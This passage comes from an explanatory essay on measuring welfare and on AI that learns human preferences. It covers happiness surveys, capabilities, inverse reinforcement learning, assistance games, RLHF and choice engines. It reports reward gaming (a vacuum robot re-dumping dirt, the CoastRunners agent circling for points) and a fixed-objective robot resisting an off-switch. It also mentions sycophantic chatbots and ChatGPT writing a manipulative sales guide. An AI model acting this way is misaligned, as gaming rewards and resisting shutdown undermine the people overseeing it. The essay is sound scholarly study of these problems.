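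People may also use words differently from the researcher who questions them. In Bernheim's example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier drinking wine than soda, but takes the soda because she has to drive home. She may have learned the word "happy" as a child from parents who used it whenever she smiled. A question about life satisfaction covers more of her life but does not specify how to weigh its parts. If her parents said she must feel "satisfied" each time she finished something difficult, she may give achievement more weight in her answer than she would when choosing how to live.

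Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, in *What do Happiness Data Mean?* (2023), asked people what they had in mind when they answered common questions about well-being. The parts of life, period and interests that people said they were considering differed from what researchers had assumed, and also between social groups. Kimball's blog post about the study, also called *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, adds that some researchers read the same answers as measuring the present moment and others a whole lifetime. This supports Bernheim's complaint, but the study also found that small changes in wording moved people towards the intended meaning. Researchers can therefore reduce the problem, though they still have to decide which meaning they want.

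Even with perfect reports of momentary feelings, we would still need a way to compare the present with the future. In Bernheim's notation, a person's overall utility at time *t* is *U*ₜ = *A*(*u*ₜ, *u*ₜ₊₁, *u*ₜ₊₂, …), where each *u* is how she feels at one moment and *A* is the rule that combines them. Asking her on her phone how she feels can at best supply the *u*'s. Kahneman and colleagues choose *A* themselves when they give all moments equal weight, and although they have a reason for this choice, they cannot derive it from anyone's reports.

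People may also not answer candidly. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with the economist Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but such low ratings were common for their happiness at an earlier time. Defenders of happiness ratings can point to physical evidence, which is harder to fake. In a study that Kahneman and Krueger describe, 228 people rated their happiness every 20 minutes during a working day, and levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, differed by 32% between the least happy fifth and the happiest fifth. This shows that the ratings are informative, but not that two people who both answer "5" feel equally good.

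People may change how they use a happiness scale. Bernheim's example is the colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Most people think they would be extremely unhappy afterward, but patients report being about as happy as everyone else. Bernheim suspects that patients have come to use the middle of the scale for what is now normal for them. Another explanation is that people adapt better than they expect, but he thinks this is probably wrong, because patients are often willing to pay large sums to have the operation reversed.

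Suppose a patient rates her feelings as a "5" both before the operation and a year after it. Her feelings may have recovered, or they may be worse while she has lowered her standard for a "5". The two explanations fit her answers equally well, however often the researcher asks. Economists call this a failure of identification, because even ideal data can't show which explanation is right without further assumptions.

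Kahneman and colleagues think a neutral feeling can serve as a fixed point for comparing feelings over time. If someone keeps each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one slightly warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The temperatures differ, but the neutral feeling is the same. This argument is more convincing for hands, which a person can compare at the same moment, than for moods a year apart.

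The patients' willingness to pay does not settle whether their reports are accurate either. They may have adapted fully and still want to swim without embarrassment, or they may overestimate how much happier the reversal would make them. Treating their willingness to pay as proof that their reports are wrong requires assuming that well-informed people pay only for what makes them happier.

Bernheim would keep self-reports but use them to predict what people would choose if they understood the consequences. Nobody chooses how likely an oil spill is, for example, but an economist can estimate from people's reported well-being what they would pay for a cleaner environment. If questions about happiness and satisfaction give different results, he can use both as predictors without deciding which measures welfare. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explore the opposite approach, appraising policies by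 experience because people's forecasts of their own feelings distort their preferences.

### Comparing choice with predicted happiness

The two approaches would rarely disagree if people always chose what they thought would make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this in surveys of 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. One of the 13 scenarios compared a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six. The researchers asked most respondents both which job they thought they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

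The two answers agreed 83% of the time overall, but the rate varied a good deal:

| Scenario and group | Answers agreed | Expected to be happier with the first option, chose the second | Expected to be happier with the second option, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, national sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
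| Interesting or practical career, Cornell students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange, Cornell students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The student figures leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way. Almost everyone who gave conflicting answers about the jobs expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money. Careless errors should have gone in both directions about equally, as the conflicting answers about fruit did. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

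Some of the gap between choice and predicted happiness may come from asking the same person both questions, which could suggest that the answers should differ. When Benjamin and colleagues asked each person only one of the questions, the average gap was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when they asked both.

They also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices within scenarios, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. But several of these aspects, especially a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status, helped predict students' choices even when predicted happiness was the same.

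These choices were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when a job is real. Still, errors in predicting happiness cannot explain the pattern, because people gave both answers with the same expectations. A hedonist can say that someone who gives up happiness for status is choosing badly, and a defender of choice can reply that the person wants something besides happiness and is entitled to count it. The experiment shows that they disagree about real cases, but not which of them is right about welfare.

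### Capabilities and adaptive preferences

Some of the eleven aspects came from work by Sen and Nussbaum on "functionings", the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A person's capability consists of the functionings that are really open to them. In a standard example of Sen's, one person is fasting and another is starving. Both are undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. Sen also argued that equal incomes can give unequal capabilities, because someone who cannot walk needs more money to get around as easily as other people do.

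In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, education and the use of the imagination, friendship, play, and control over one's surroundings. She presents them as a minimum that governments owe everyone, not as a complete account of a good life. Her position is still close to an objective list theory of welfare, which holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

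The main argument for looking beyond preferences and happiness is that both can adapt to bad circumstances. Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until they learned about other ways of living through a government programme. Afterwards they were much less contented, and petitioned for water and electricity. An observer who judged their welfare by their demands or their contentment would have concluded that the programme had harmed them.

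Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Sen found a similar pattern in how people report their health. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen thought the widows' answers reflected how little they had learned to expect rather than how healthy they were.

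Someone who defines welfare by informed preferences can reply that the women wanted clean water as soon as they understood that they could have it. This is a good answer to Nussbaum's example, but it works less well for a woman who has built her self-respect around not needing an education. If she already knows that girls elsewhere go to school, and has met some of them, more information may not change her mind.

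However, adapting to circumstances is not always a misfortune. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting has also adapted her wants to what she can get, and few people would tell her to keep longing for the piano. We need a view about which opportunities matter to say that the uneducated woman has lost something the conductor has not. Sen and Nussbaum can accept this, because they never claimed that preferences alone could provide such a view. But it means that adaptive preferences cannot by themselves show which goods belong on the list.

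Someone who trusts the colostomy patients' reports of happiness will say that they have recovered their welfare. Sen or Nussbaum would also ask whether they can work, travel and see friends as they did before, since a patient who says she is perfectly happy may have stopped going out.

### Whether a list is paternalistic

Anyone who lists what is good for other people seems to claim to know better than they do. Nussbaum answers that governments should promote capabilities, which are what people are able to do and be, and let each person choose which of these to turn into functionings, which are what they actually do and are. Someone with plenty of food can still fast, and someone with time for play can still work every weekend. Sen went further and declined to fix a list, because he thought communities should settle it by public discussion.

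This largely answers the charge that capabilities lead to coercion. If a town builds a library, nobody has to read. But some residents would rather the town had spent the money on a swimming pool, and if it tells them that they are better off, it relies on its own view of what matters. Thoma's ideal of anti-paternalism applies to measuring welfare as well as to coercion, since economists who follow it avoid imposing anyone else's idea of what is good for a person. By that standard, a policy can leave everyone free to choose and still rest on a paternalistic measure of welfare.

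A drawback of this answer is that if the person who is fasting has the same capabilities as a neighbour who eats well, capabilities cannot show which of them has the better life. Capabilities measure the opportunity for welfare, and in this they resemble Sugden's opportunity criterion, but Sen gives weight to what the opportunities are. Under Sugden's criterion, an eleventh flavour of ice cream and a first supply of clean water are both simply improvements, whereas Sen would count the water as a far greater one.

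### Weighing one good against another

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the job with more money and less sleep is better for the woman who takes it. On the happiness view, he would ask her how she feels at points throughout the day for several months, then compare her answers with those of similar people in the other job. On the capability view, he would find out whether she can stay healthy, see her family and afford a decent home.

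The happiness researcher could then add up the ratings of her moments without asking what she prefers, provided that his scale has equal steps. He has to know, for example, whether an hour of pain at 6 is as bad as two hours at 3. He could ask her which she would rather have, but then he would be relying on her preferences again. He can avoid this by counting only the time she spends in an unpleasant state, as the U-index does, but this ignores how unpleasant the state is.

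Capabilities are harder to add up, because health and education have no common unit. Suppose one town scores 0.9 for health and 0.5 for education, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first town is ahead by 0.70 to 0.65. If education counts twice as much as health, the second is ahead by about 0.67 to 0.63. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, gives equal weight to health, education and income, but the data don't determine those weights.

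Comparing two towns requires no weights when one does better on every good, and Sen was content to leave many other comparisons open. Nussbaum holds that each capability has a minimum level, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A town that cannot afford both a clinic and a school must still decide which to build first. If its council asks the residents, it is relying on their preferences, but only to rank goods already on the list. Adaptive preferences then have less influence than they would if preferences determined the whole measure, though they still have some, since people who have never been to school may give education the least weight.

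## The proposal that AI should learn what people want from what they do

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a household robot should work out what its owner prefers from what she does, and should keep treating its conclusions as uncertain. A town council can ask residents whether they would rather have a clinic or a school, but someone who builds a robot can't list every situation the robot will meet, let alone ask its future owner to rank the possible outcomes.

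### Objectives that nobody can write down

Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers specify. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI and thinks it is a mistake. It works for chess, where the rules define winning, but elsewhere designers nearly always leave something out of the objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designers could reward it for a clean floor instead, but then it would score highest by keeping the children out of the kitchen.

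People's behaviour shows much of what the designers left out. An owner may never have said that she dislikes noise during phone calls, but she closes the study door whenever the phone rings. Russell counts commands, requests and inaction as behaviour, along with the things people make and the institutions they live under. If a vase has stood on the same shelf for ten years, somebody probably wants it to stay there unbroken.

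Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* reduces the proposal to three principles:

1. The machine aims only to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

### Why an uncertain machine has a reason to ask

Suppose a gardening robot calculates a 60% chance that its owner would like an old pear tree cut down, making it worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, making it worth −10. On average, cutting down the tree is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the robot had no way to learn more, it would cut the tree down, and its uncertainty would not affect its decision.

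But suppose the robot can announce its plan and wait. The owner will stop it if she loves the tree and let it continue if she doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot serves its own objective better by waiting. An article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, describes a similar game that Russell and his colleagues used to study off-switches. A robot with the fixed objective of clearing the garden would lose by letting its owner switch it off. But if the robot is uncertain what she wants, her reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do something she would hate. Russell also reports that such a robot will generally avoid changing things when it doesn't know how much people value them.

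The calculation changes if the owner sometimes judges wrongly. If she makes the right decision about the tree with probability *p*, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 × *p* − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4. This is more than the 2 expected from sawing without asking only if *p* is above 0.6. If she is half asleep and right only half the time, asking is worth 1, and the robot does better to start sawing. The argument for deference therefore depends on the owner knowing something the robot does not. Her right to decide about her own tree counts only to the extent that she cares about being asked.

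A robot that is certain what she wants also gains nothing by asking, even if it is wrong. Russell's more general result is that a robot of this kind will not, on average, leave people worse off by their own preferences, but this depends on assumptions about the probabilities it starts with. If its designers assigned zero probability to her loving the tree, her pleading will not change its estimate.

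### A target wider than welfare

Russell defines a person's objectives as her "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a complete future includes everything that will happen to anyone. Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery therefore counts, even if the recovery does Parfit no good. A robot that followed Russell's first principle would pour Jill's water to help her keep her promise. It would also help her give most of her savings to flood victims if she most wanted to do that, even if it would leave her worse off.

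Welfare economists had to separate the choices people make for their own benefit from those they make for others. Russell's robot avoids this difficulty because it can learn from both. But the wider target also includes malice and envy, and Russell lists the preferences of evil people and the desire to have more than others among the unsolved problems. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he calls machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. By that definition, a machine can be beneficial to Jill while lowering her welfare.

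Most machines will also affect more than one person, which raises the problem of how to combine different people's preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) connects this problem to the impossibility theorems of voting theory.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function and the system learns behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. For a kitchen robot that observes its owner every morning, a simple version would work like this:

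1. Record what she does in each situation. She grinds coffee beans and ignores the bread.
2. List possible reward functions, such as one that gives 5 points for coffee and 1 for toast, and another that gives 1 for coffee and 5 for toast.
3. Assume something about how she chooses, for example that she always does whatever earns her the most points.
4. Work out what she would do under each reward function, and keep the ones that match what she did.

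Usually many reward functions match a person's observed behaviour. One that gives zero points for everything fits any behaviour, since no action would be better than another. Researchers therefore add a rule for choosing among the reward functions, or start with a probability for each and update it as they observe more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using this method alone. The first is that if the owner wants coffee, a robot that adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by making the robot's objective to get *her* what she wants. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) made a similar complaint about language models. He argued that because companies train them to imitate people, they are likely to acquire human goals as their own, and gave the example of AI systems that try to persuade people to marry them.

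The second flaw is that the method treats the owner as if she were acting alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this can go badly in a block-building task. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows one there or on top. She puts a block at the side. If she were acting alone, she would always do this for the first shape and half the time for the second, so on that assumption her move favours the first shape by only two to one.

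Suppose the robot started with a probability of 25% for the shape she wants. Its new probability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%, so it still adds a block that suits the other shape. Putting her block on top would make things worse. If the robot starts below one third for the right shape, she can't stop it from building the wrong one, however rational it assumes her to be.

### The assistance game

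Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both receive the same score, which depends on the person's reward function, but only she knows that function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as she acts. Because they share a score, she benefits when the robot learns and so has a reason to teach it. Researchers originally called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and now call it an assistance game.

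In one example, a woman makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. The robot is told only that the two values add up to 1, and it initially assigns equal probability to every possible split.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. The robot can infer that she values paperclips more, but not how much more. Its average estimate of a paperclip's value to her is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Making one item that she likes slightly less therefore loses her 0.04 on her own items but gains her 3.2 on the robot's. A robot's designers should expect people to act differently from how they would if the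 robot were absent, and should not treat every such difference as an error.

The block-builder can also succeed if the robot considers that her move may be a message. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have shown it clearly by putting her block on top. She put it at the side, so she probably wants the first shape. Some researchers worry that such a robot will make mistakes when people are not trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even then it responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. This seems right for the block-builder, who had no way to correct the other robot, but a person who reached for the side without thinking might prefer a robot that read less into the action.

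Assistance games are also very hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for everything it might later believe about the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method avoids this only where a single action can reveal the person's goal. In his 2024 talk, Russell reported promising early work on an assistant that helps people build things in the video game Minecraft, but said such systems were still some distance from replacing chatbots.

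### Learning from comparisons

Chatbot developers commonly use a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, writing in 2026, describe it as a conventional approach that trains systems to win people's approval, which developers measure through thumbs-up buttons or choices between two answers. With pairs of answers, the basic version has four steps:

1. The chatbot produces two answers to the same request.
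2. A person picks the one she prefers.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. They adjust the scores until these predict people's choices as well as possible.
4. They train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

A variant called direct preference optimization trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that both methods, like inverse reinforcement learning, assume that a numerical score can represent people's preferences well.

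To get from choices to scores, researchers usually assume that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is:

P(A over B) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))]

Here *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the scores, or utilities, that the two answers have for the person choosing, and exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The parameter β (beta) measures how closely her choices follow the scores. If β is zero, she chooses at random. As β grows, she becomes more likely to choose the answer with the higher score, however small the difference.

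Suppose people choose A 73% of the time, and the developers set β to 1. They can find the difference between the scores as follows:

1. Divide the probability of choosing A by the probability of choosing B. This gives 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.70.
2. According to the formula, this ratio equals exp(β[*u*(A) − *u*(B)]).
3. Take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives β[*u*(A) − *u*(B)] ≈ 0.99.
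4. Since β is 1, the difference between the scores is about 1.

The developers set β to 1, though the data did not require that value. If they had set it to 2, the same choices would have given a difference in score of about 0.5. The comparisons also can't show whether A should score 1 and B 0, or A 101 and B 100. And the 73% figure could come from one person who wavers or from a hundred people, of whom 73 always choose A and 27 always choose B.

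A person rating an answer judges it as she reads it, before she knows how well it works. She may give a recipe a thumbs-up and find out hours later that the cake has collapsed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac criticize this kind of feedback for tending to neglect what happens later. People may also approve of an answer because it flatters them.

Training on comparisons follows Russell's third principle, since the scores come from people's behaviour, but in its basic form it doesn't follow his second. Once developers have trained the reward model, they treat its scores as the objective, even where they had few comparisons to go on. A chatbot trained this way may still ask what a user means, but only if the people who compared the answers tended to prefer such questions.

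### Which premises the methods rely on

These methods also assume Bernheim's three premises. The simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people always act in the way that best satisfies their preferences, which is a strong version of the premise that preferences guide choices. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed the loser of a chess game had played perfectly might conclude that she wanted to lose.

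The choice formula allows for random slips, but as long as β is positive, it gives a higher score to whichever option a person chooses more than half the time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. If she accepts 73% of the cigarettes people offer her, the formula may predict her next choice very well, but it scores smoking above refusing and treats her refusals as slips. Evans and colleagues therefore replaced random slips with a model of how false beliefs and temptation lead people astray.

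The model treats preferences as coherent and stable by giving each option one score, regardless of what else is on offer or when the person chooses. Each new option adds a term to the formula's denominator, which lowers the probabilities of all the others in the same proportion. If Ben is more likely to take salad than a sandwich when those are the only options, he must still be more likely to take salad than the sandwich when the menu includes soup. His change to the sandwich would count as a slip, as would a real change of mind between the first lunch and the last.

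Only developers who also claim that the system is good for people need to assume that people are the best judges of their own good.

| Modelling assumption | Premise it relies on | How researchers have relaxed it |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the option with the highest score | Preferences guide choices | The choice formula allows random slips; Evans and colleagues add false beliefs and temptation; assistance games allow for teaching |
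| People choose for their own benefit | Preferences guide choices, in the part about self-interest | Russell drops it by counting everything a person prefers |
| Each option has one fixed score | Preferences are coherent and stable | Evans and colleagues let choices reverse over time, but keep fixed scores underneath |
| A higher score means the person is better off | People judge their own good best | None of these methods tests it; Russell's target does not require it |

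### Modelling ignorant and tempted choosers

Evans and colleagues represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In their example, a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

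The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice and a donut is worth 6. When she sets out, the donut shop is three minutes away and the café is five. If she discounts by dividing each value by one plus the delay in minutes, the donut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the café meal is worth 10/6, or about 1.67, so she heads for the café. At the donut shop's door, the donut is worth its full 6 and the café meal, still two minutes away, is worth only 3.33, so she goes in and has a donut. Beth has similar preferences but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

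Evans and colleagues treat Beth's detour as evidence that she values the café and expects to be tempted, whereas a method that allowed only for random slips would treat it as a mistake. Their program models many possible people, each with particular preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, and a tendency to discount. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, and uses this to update the probability that Beth matches each one. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, the program also gives some probability to her heading there without knowing this.

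In one case, someone eats at the donut shop twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that this person prefers donuts, but Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. They showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% also thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. The result shows that many people do not simply count visits, but is also consistent with an even split.

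Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because the judges could not check what the imaginary diner really preferred. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs other standards. Their model measures preferences by what the meals are worth without discounting, so it assumes that Alice's donut is a lapse. Infante and colleagues would ask why her judgment at the start of her walk should count for more than her judgment at the shop door. A robot that followed Russell's advice could ask her which way she wants to go, but her answer might depend on whether it asked at home or outside the donut shop.

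## Proposals that AI should serve considered judgements, interests or agreed norms instead

If Alice's answer depends on whether the robot asks her at home or outside the donut shop, its designers have to decide which answer it should act on. They cannot settle this by modelling her behaviour better. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that training an AI system on people's existing choices is not enough to make it ethical, because people can choose badly. Its designers also need a view about what it should aim at.

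### Six possible targets

Gabriel lists six things that a system could aim at. Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant to find her "the cheapest car with a big boot":

| Target | What the system does | What it might offer Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | The cheapest car with a big boot, which has no engine |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | The cheapest car with a big boot that she can safely drive |
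| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | A red convertible, like the ones she keeps clicking on |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A hybrid that costs more to buy and much less to run |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | A bicycle, because she needs the exercise |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | The car that pollutes her neighbours' air least |

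Gabriel objects to having AI follow instructions because a system may take them too literally. Developers once trained a system to maximize its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Following the user's intentions is better, but the user may be misinformed or mean to do harm. A very fast system also can't wait for the user to form an intention about everything it does.

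Revealed preferences could guide such a system when Maya isn't available. But her behaviour is evidence only about situations she has already met, and she may never have faced an emergency on a motorway. More fundamentally, Gabriel sees no clear reason to give revealed preferences any authority. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or extreme impatience. They also have preferences about how other people live, including whom their neighbours sleep with, and some of these preferences are malicious. People also adapt to having little, as the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh had done.

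Using informed preferences corrects for ignorance, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself or others. Gabriel is more favourable to aligning AI with people's interests. He thinks people disagree less about the value of health, shelter and friendship than about what it is rational to want. But stealing a car might be in someone's interest, and that would not entitle them to do it. A person's interests also don't determine how an AI system should weigh them against other people's.

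Gabriel therefore prefers values, by which he means moral principles that can combine the other targets. An assistant might follow Maya's instructions within limits set by other people's rights, much as Mill would let people act as they wish unless they harm others. Because reasonable people disagree about morality, Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose the principles rather than trying to identify the true moral theory. His approach gives more guidance on harm to others than on harm Maya might do to herself. Mill's principle leaves her free to buy the convertible, but it doesn't determine which car the assistant should rank first.

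### Helping people reach their considered judgment

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that algorithms should help people choose what they would choose after careful thought. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term they take from Rawls's work on moral judgment. A choice in reflective equilibrium is close to an informed preference, but it reflects only information the person could feasibly have had at the time. By this standard, if Maya buys a car and a better one comes out a month later, her decision was not a mistake.

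They write *D*(*X*) for what a person actually decides, given her circumstances and preferences *X*, and *D*\*(*X*) for what she would decide at reflective equilibrium. Her error is then:

ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

Suppose Maya is about to spend £17,000 on a car but would spend £14,000 if she thought it through. Her error is £3,000. Her brother is about to spend £9,000 and on reflection would spend £11,000, so his error is −£2,000. Ludwig and colleagues use the error to compare three familiar approaches:

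- Economists who defer to revealed preferences assume that errors are close to zero, so they would leave both siblings alone.
- Those who nudge people assume that most errors go in the same direction. A nudge towards cheaper cars would help Maya and harm her brother.
- Designers of recommender systems assume that errors average out among similar people. If everyone like Maya overspends by £3,000, a system trained on their purchases will recommend overspending.

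None of these approaches allows for both large mistakes and real differences in what people want. Ludwig and colleagues base a better approach on Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme that Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi designed. A consultant discussed savings with each employee, and those who weren't ready to save more immediately could commit to saving part of their future pay rises. In the first trial, 286 of the 315 employees approached wanted the advice. Of those who met the consultant, 28% increased their savings immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase.

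An algorithm could do something similar for Maya. It could rewrite the terms of a car loan in plain language, predict how far she will drive or how likely she is to lose her job before repaying the loan, and warn her about common errors. For example, people buy too many convertibles on hot days because they expect their future tastes to resemble today's. Ludwig and colleagues tried the first of these by asking a language model to explain two credit card offers, and the explanation made the late fees much easier to find. They expect it would help people understand the offers better, but they did not test this.

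The main difficulty is telling whether advice has brought Maya closer to her considered judgment. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users further suggestions and different descriptions of the same options. If the users' choices don't change, that is some evidence that they have reached reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues admit that the test is imperfect. A stubborn buyer who ignores all advice would pass it, and a thoughtful one could fail. For example, SuperReasoner knows everything about cream cake but may still choose it only when he sees it.

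The proposal assumes that Maya would make a definite choice on reflection, though it does not require people's actual choices to follow their preferences. Suppose that, after the best possible advice, she picks the convertible whenever the sun is out and an estate car whenever it rains. Then there may be no *D*\*(*X*) from which to measure her error. The proposal still assumes coherent and stable preferences, but they are the ones she would have after thinking rather than the ones she has now. Ludwig and colleagues also treat those later preferences as the standard for a good decision, so they still rely on Maya to judge her own good, once she has thought about it.

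### Choice engines

Ludwig and colleagues care about Maya's decision and not how she reaches it, so an algorithm could do much of the reflection for her. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) describes AI tools of this kind, which he calls "choice engines". They collect information about a person and recommend what to choose.

Their main advantage over labels and taxes is that they can treat people differently. In a draft of the article, *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein cites research showing that graphic warnings on sugary drinks can have a much smaller effect on people with poor self-control than on people who don't need the help, and that the average person would pay about a dollar to avoid seeing them. A policy can therefore lead people to drink less sugar on average and still leave them worse off overall.

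For a car, a choice engine could work like this:

1. Maya describes what she needs, what she likes and how far she drives.
2. The engine adds up what each car would cost her over several years, including fuel.
3. It labels three suitable cars "good", "better" and "best", and explains the ranking.
4. It lets her see other cars if she asks. She could also ask for a ranking that counts the harm from each car's emissions, at perhaps $100 for each ton of carbon.

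Suppose a hybrid costs $3,000 more than a similar petrol car and saves $800 a year in fuel for ten years. Discounted at 4% a year, those savings are worth about $6,490 today, so the hybrid would leave Maya about $3,490 better off. Sunstein cites an estimate by the economist Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues that buyers give a dollar of discounted fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. At that rate, Maya would value the savings at between about $1,040 and $2,530, less than the extra $3,000, and would turn the hybrid down. Sunstein attributes such choices to present bias, and a choice engine could correct for it by showing her the total cost.

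The evidence for this bias is mixed. Sunstein also cites studies in which buyers responded strongly to petrol prices, and one in which telling people a great deal about fuel economy did not change which cars they bought. Those buyers may have cared more about comfort or speed. This is one reason Sunstein wants choice engines to leave people a good deal of freedom. If Maya says she prefers the petrol car's handling, the engine can take that into account, though it may not be able to tell whether she would pay $3,490 for that handling.

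To call Maya's impatience a mistake, Sunstein also has to assume something about how people should weigh their future well-being. He imagines a man named John who thinks of next year's John as a different person and doesn't much care what happens to him. Sunstein assumes that a rational person adds together the well-being of all his future selves, and discounts it only for reasons such as the chance of dying first. Many people would agree, but this rule does not come from Maya's choices or from the prices of fuel and cars, so an engine that uses it relies partly on Sunstein's judgment about what makes a life go well.

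Sunstein warns that the owners of a choice engine could also use it to exploit people's biases. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It recommended showing customers even more expensive cars first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price, and letting them take the car home so that they come to value it more, as the students did with their coffee mugs. A dealer's engine that detected Maya's impatience could hide the fuel costs from her. Sunstein therefore wants consumer protection law to cover choice engines, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than others.

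Ludwig and colleagues are more hopeful. They compare algorithms to "adaptive armor" because a language model can find a late fee wherever the lender puts it, while regulators take years to respond to each new trick. This seems right if the algorithm acts on Maya's behalf, but one supplied by the lender offers her no protection.

Sunstein argued in *Liberal AI* (2026) that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity while helping them avoid mistakes. The Cosmos Institute's blog post *Brave New Nudge* replies that a choice engine's "greatest danger is that it works". Maya could overrule an honest engine at any time, but it would be right so often that overruling it would start to feel like pride, and eventually she would stop wanting to. Mill thought people develop judgment by exercising it, so he would have reason to worry about this even if every car the engine chose suited her.

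Ludwig and colleagues suggest that algorithms can also train people to choose better. In a trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, a course that included practice on a simulator reduced non-lethal use of force by 23%. The simulator put officers in ambiguous situations and showed them errors in their decisions. Training Maya to choose cars this way seems harder, because someone would first have to know which car was right for her.

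### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that improving people's preferences before an AI system acts on them does not go far enough. They criticize four claims, which they call "preferentist", and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a numerical score can represent.
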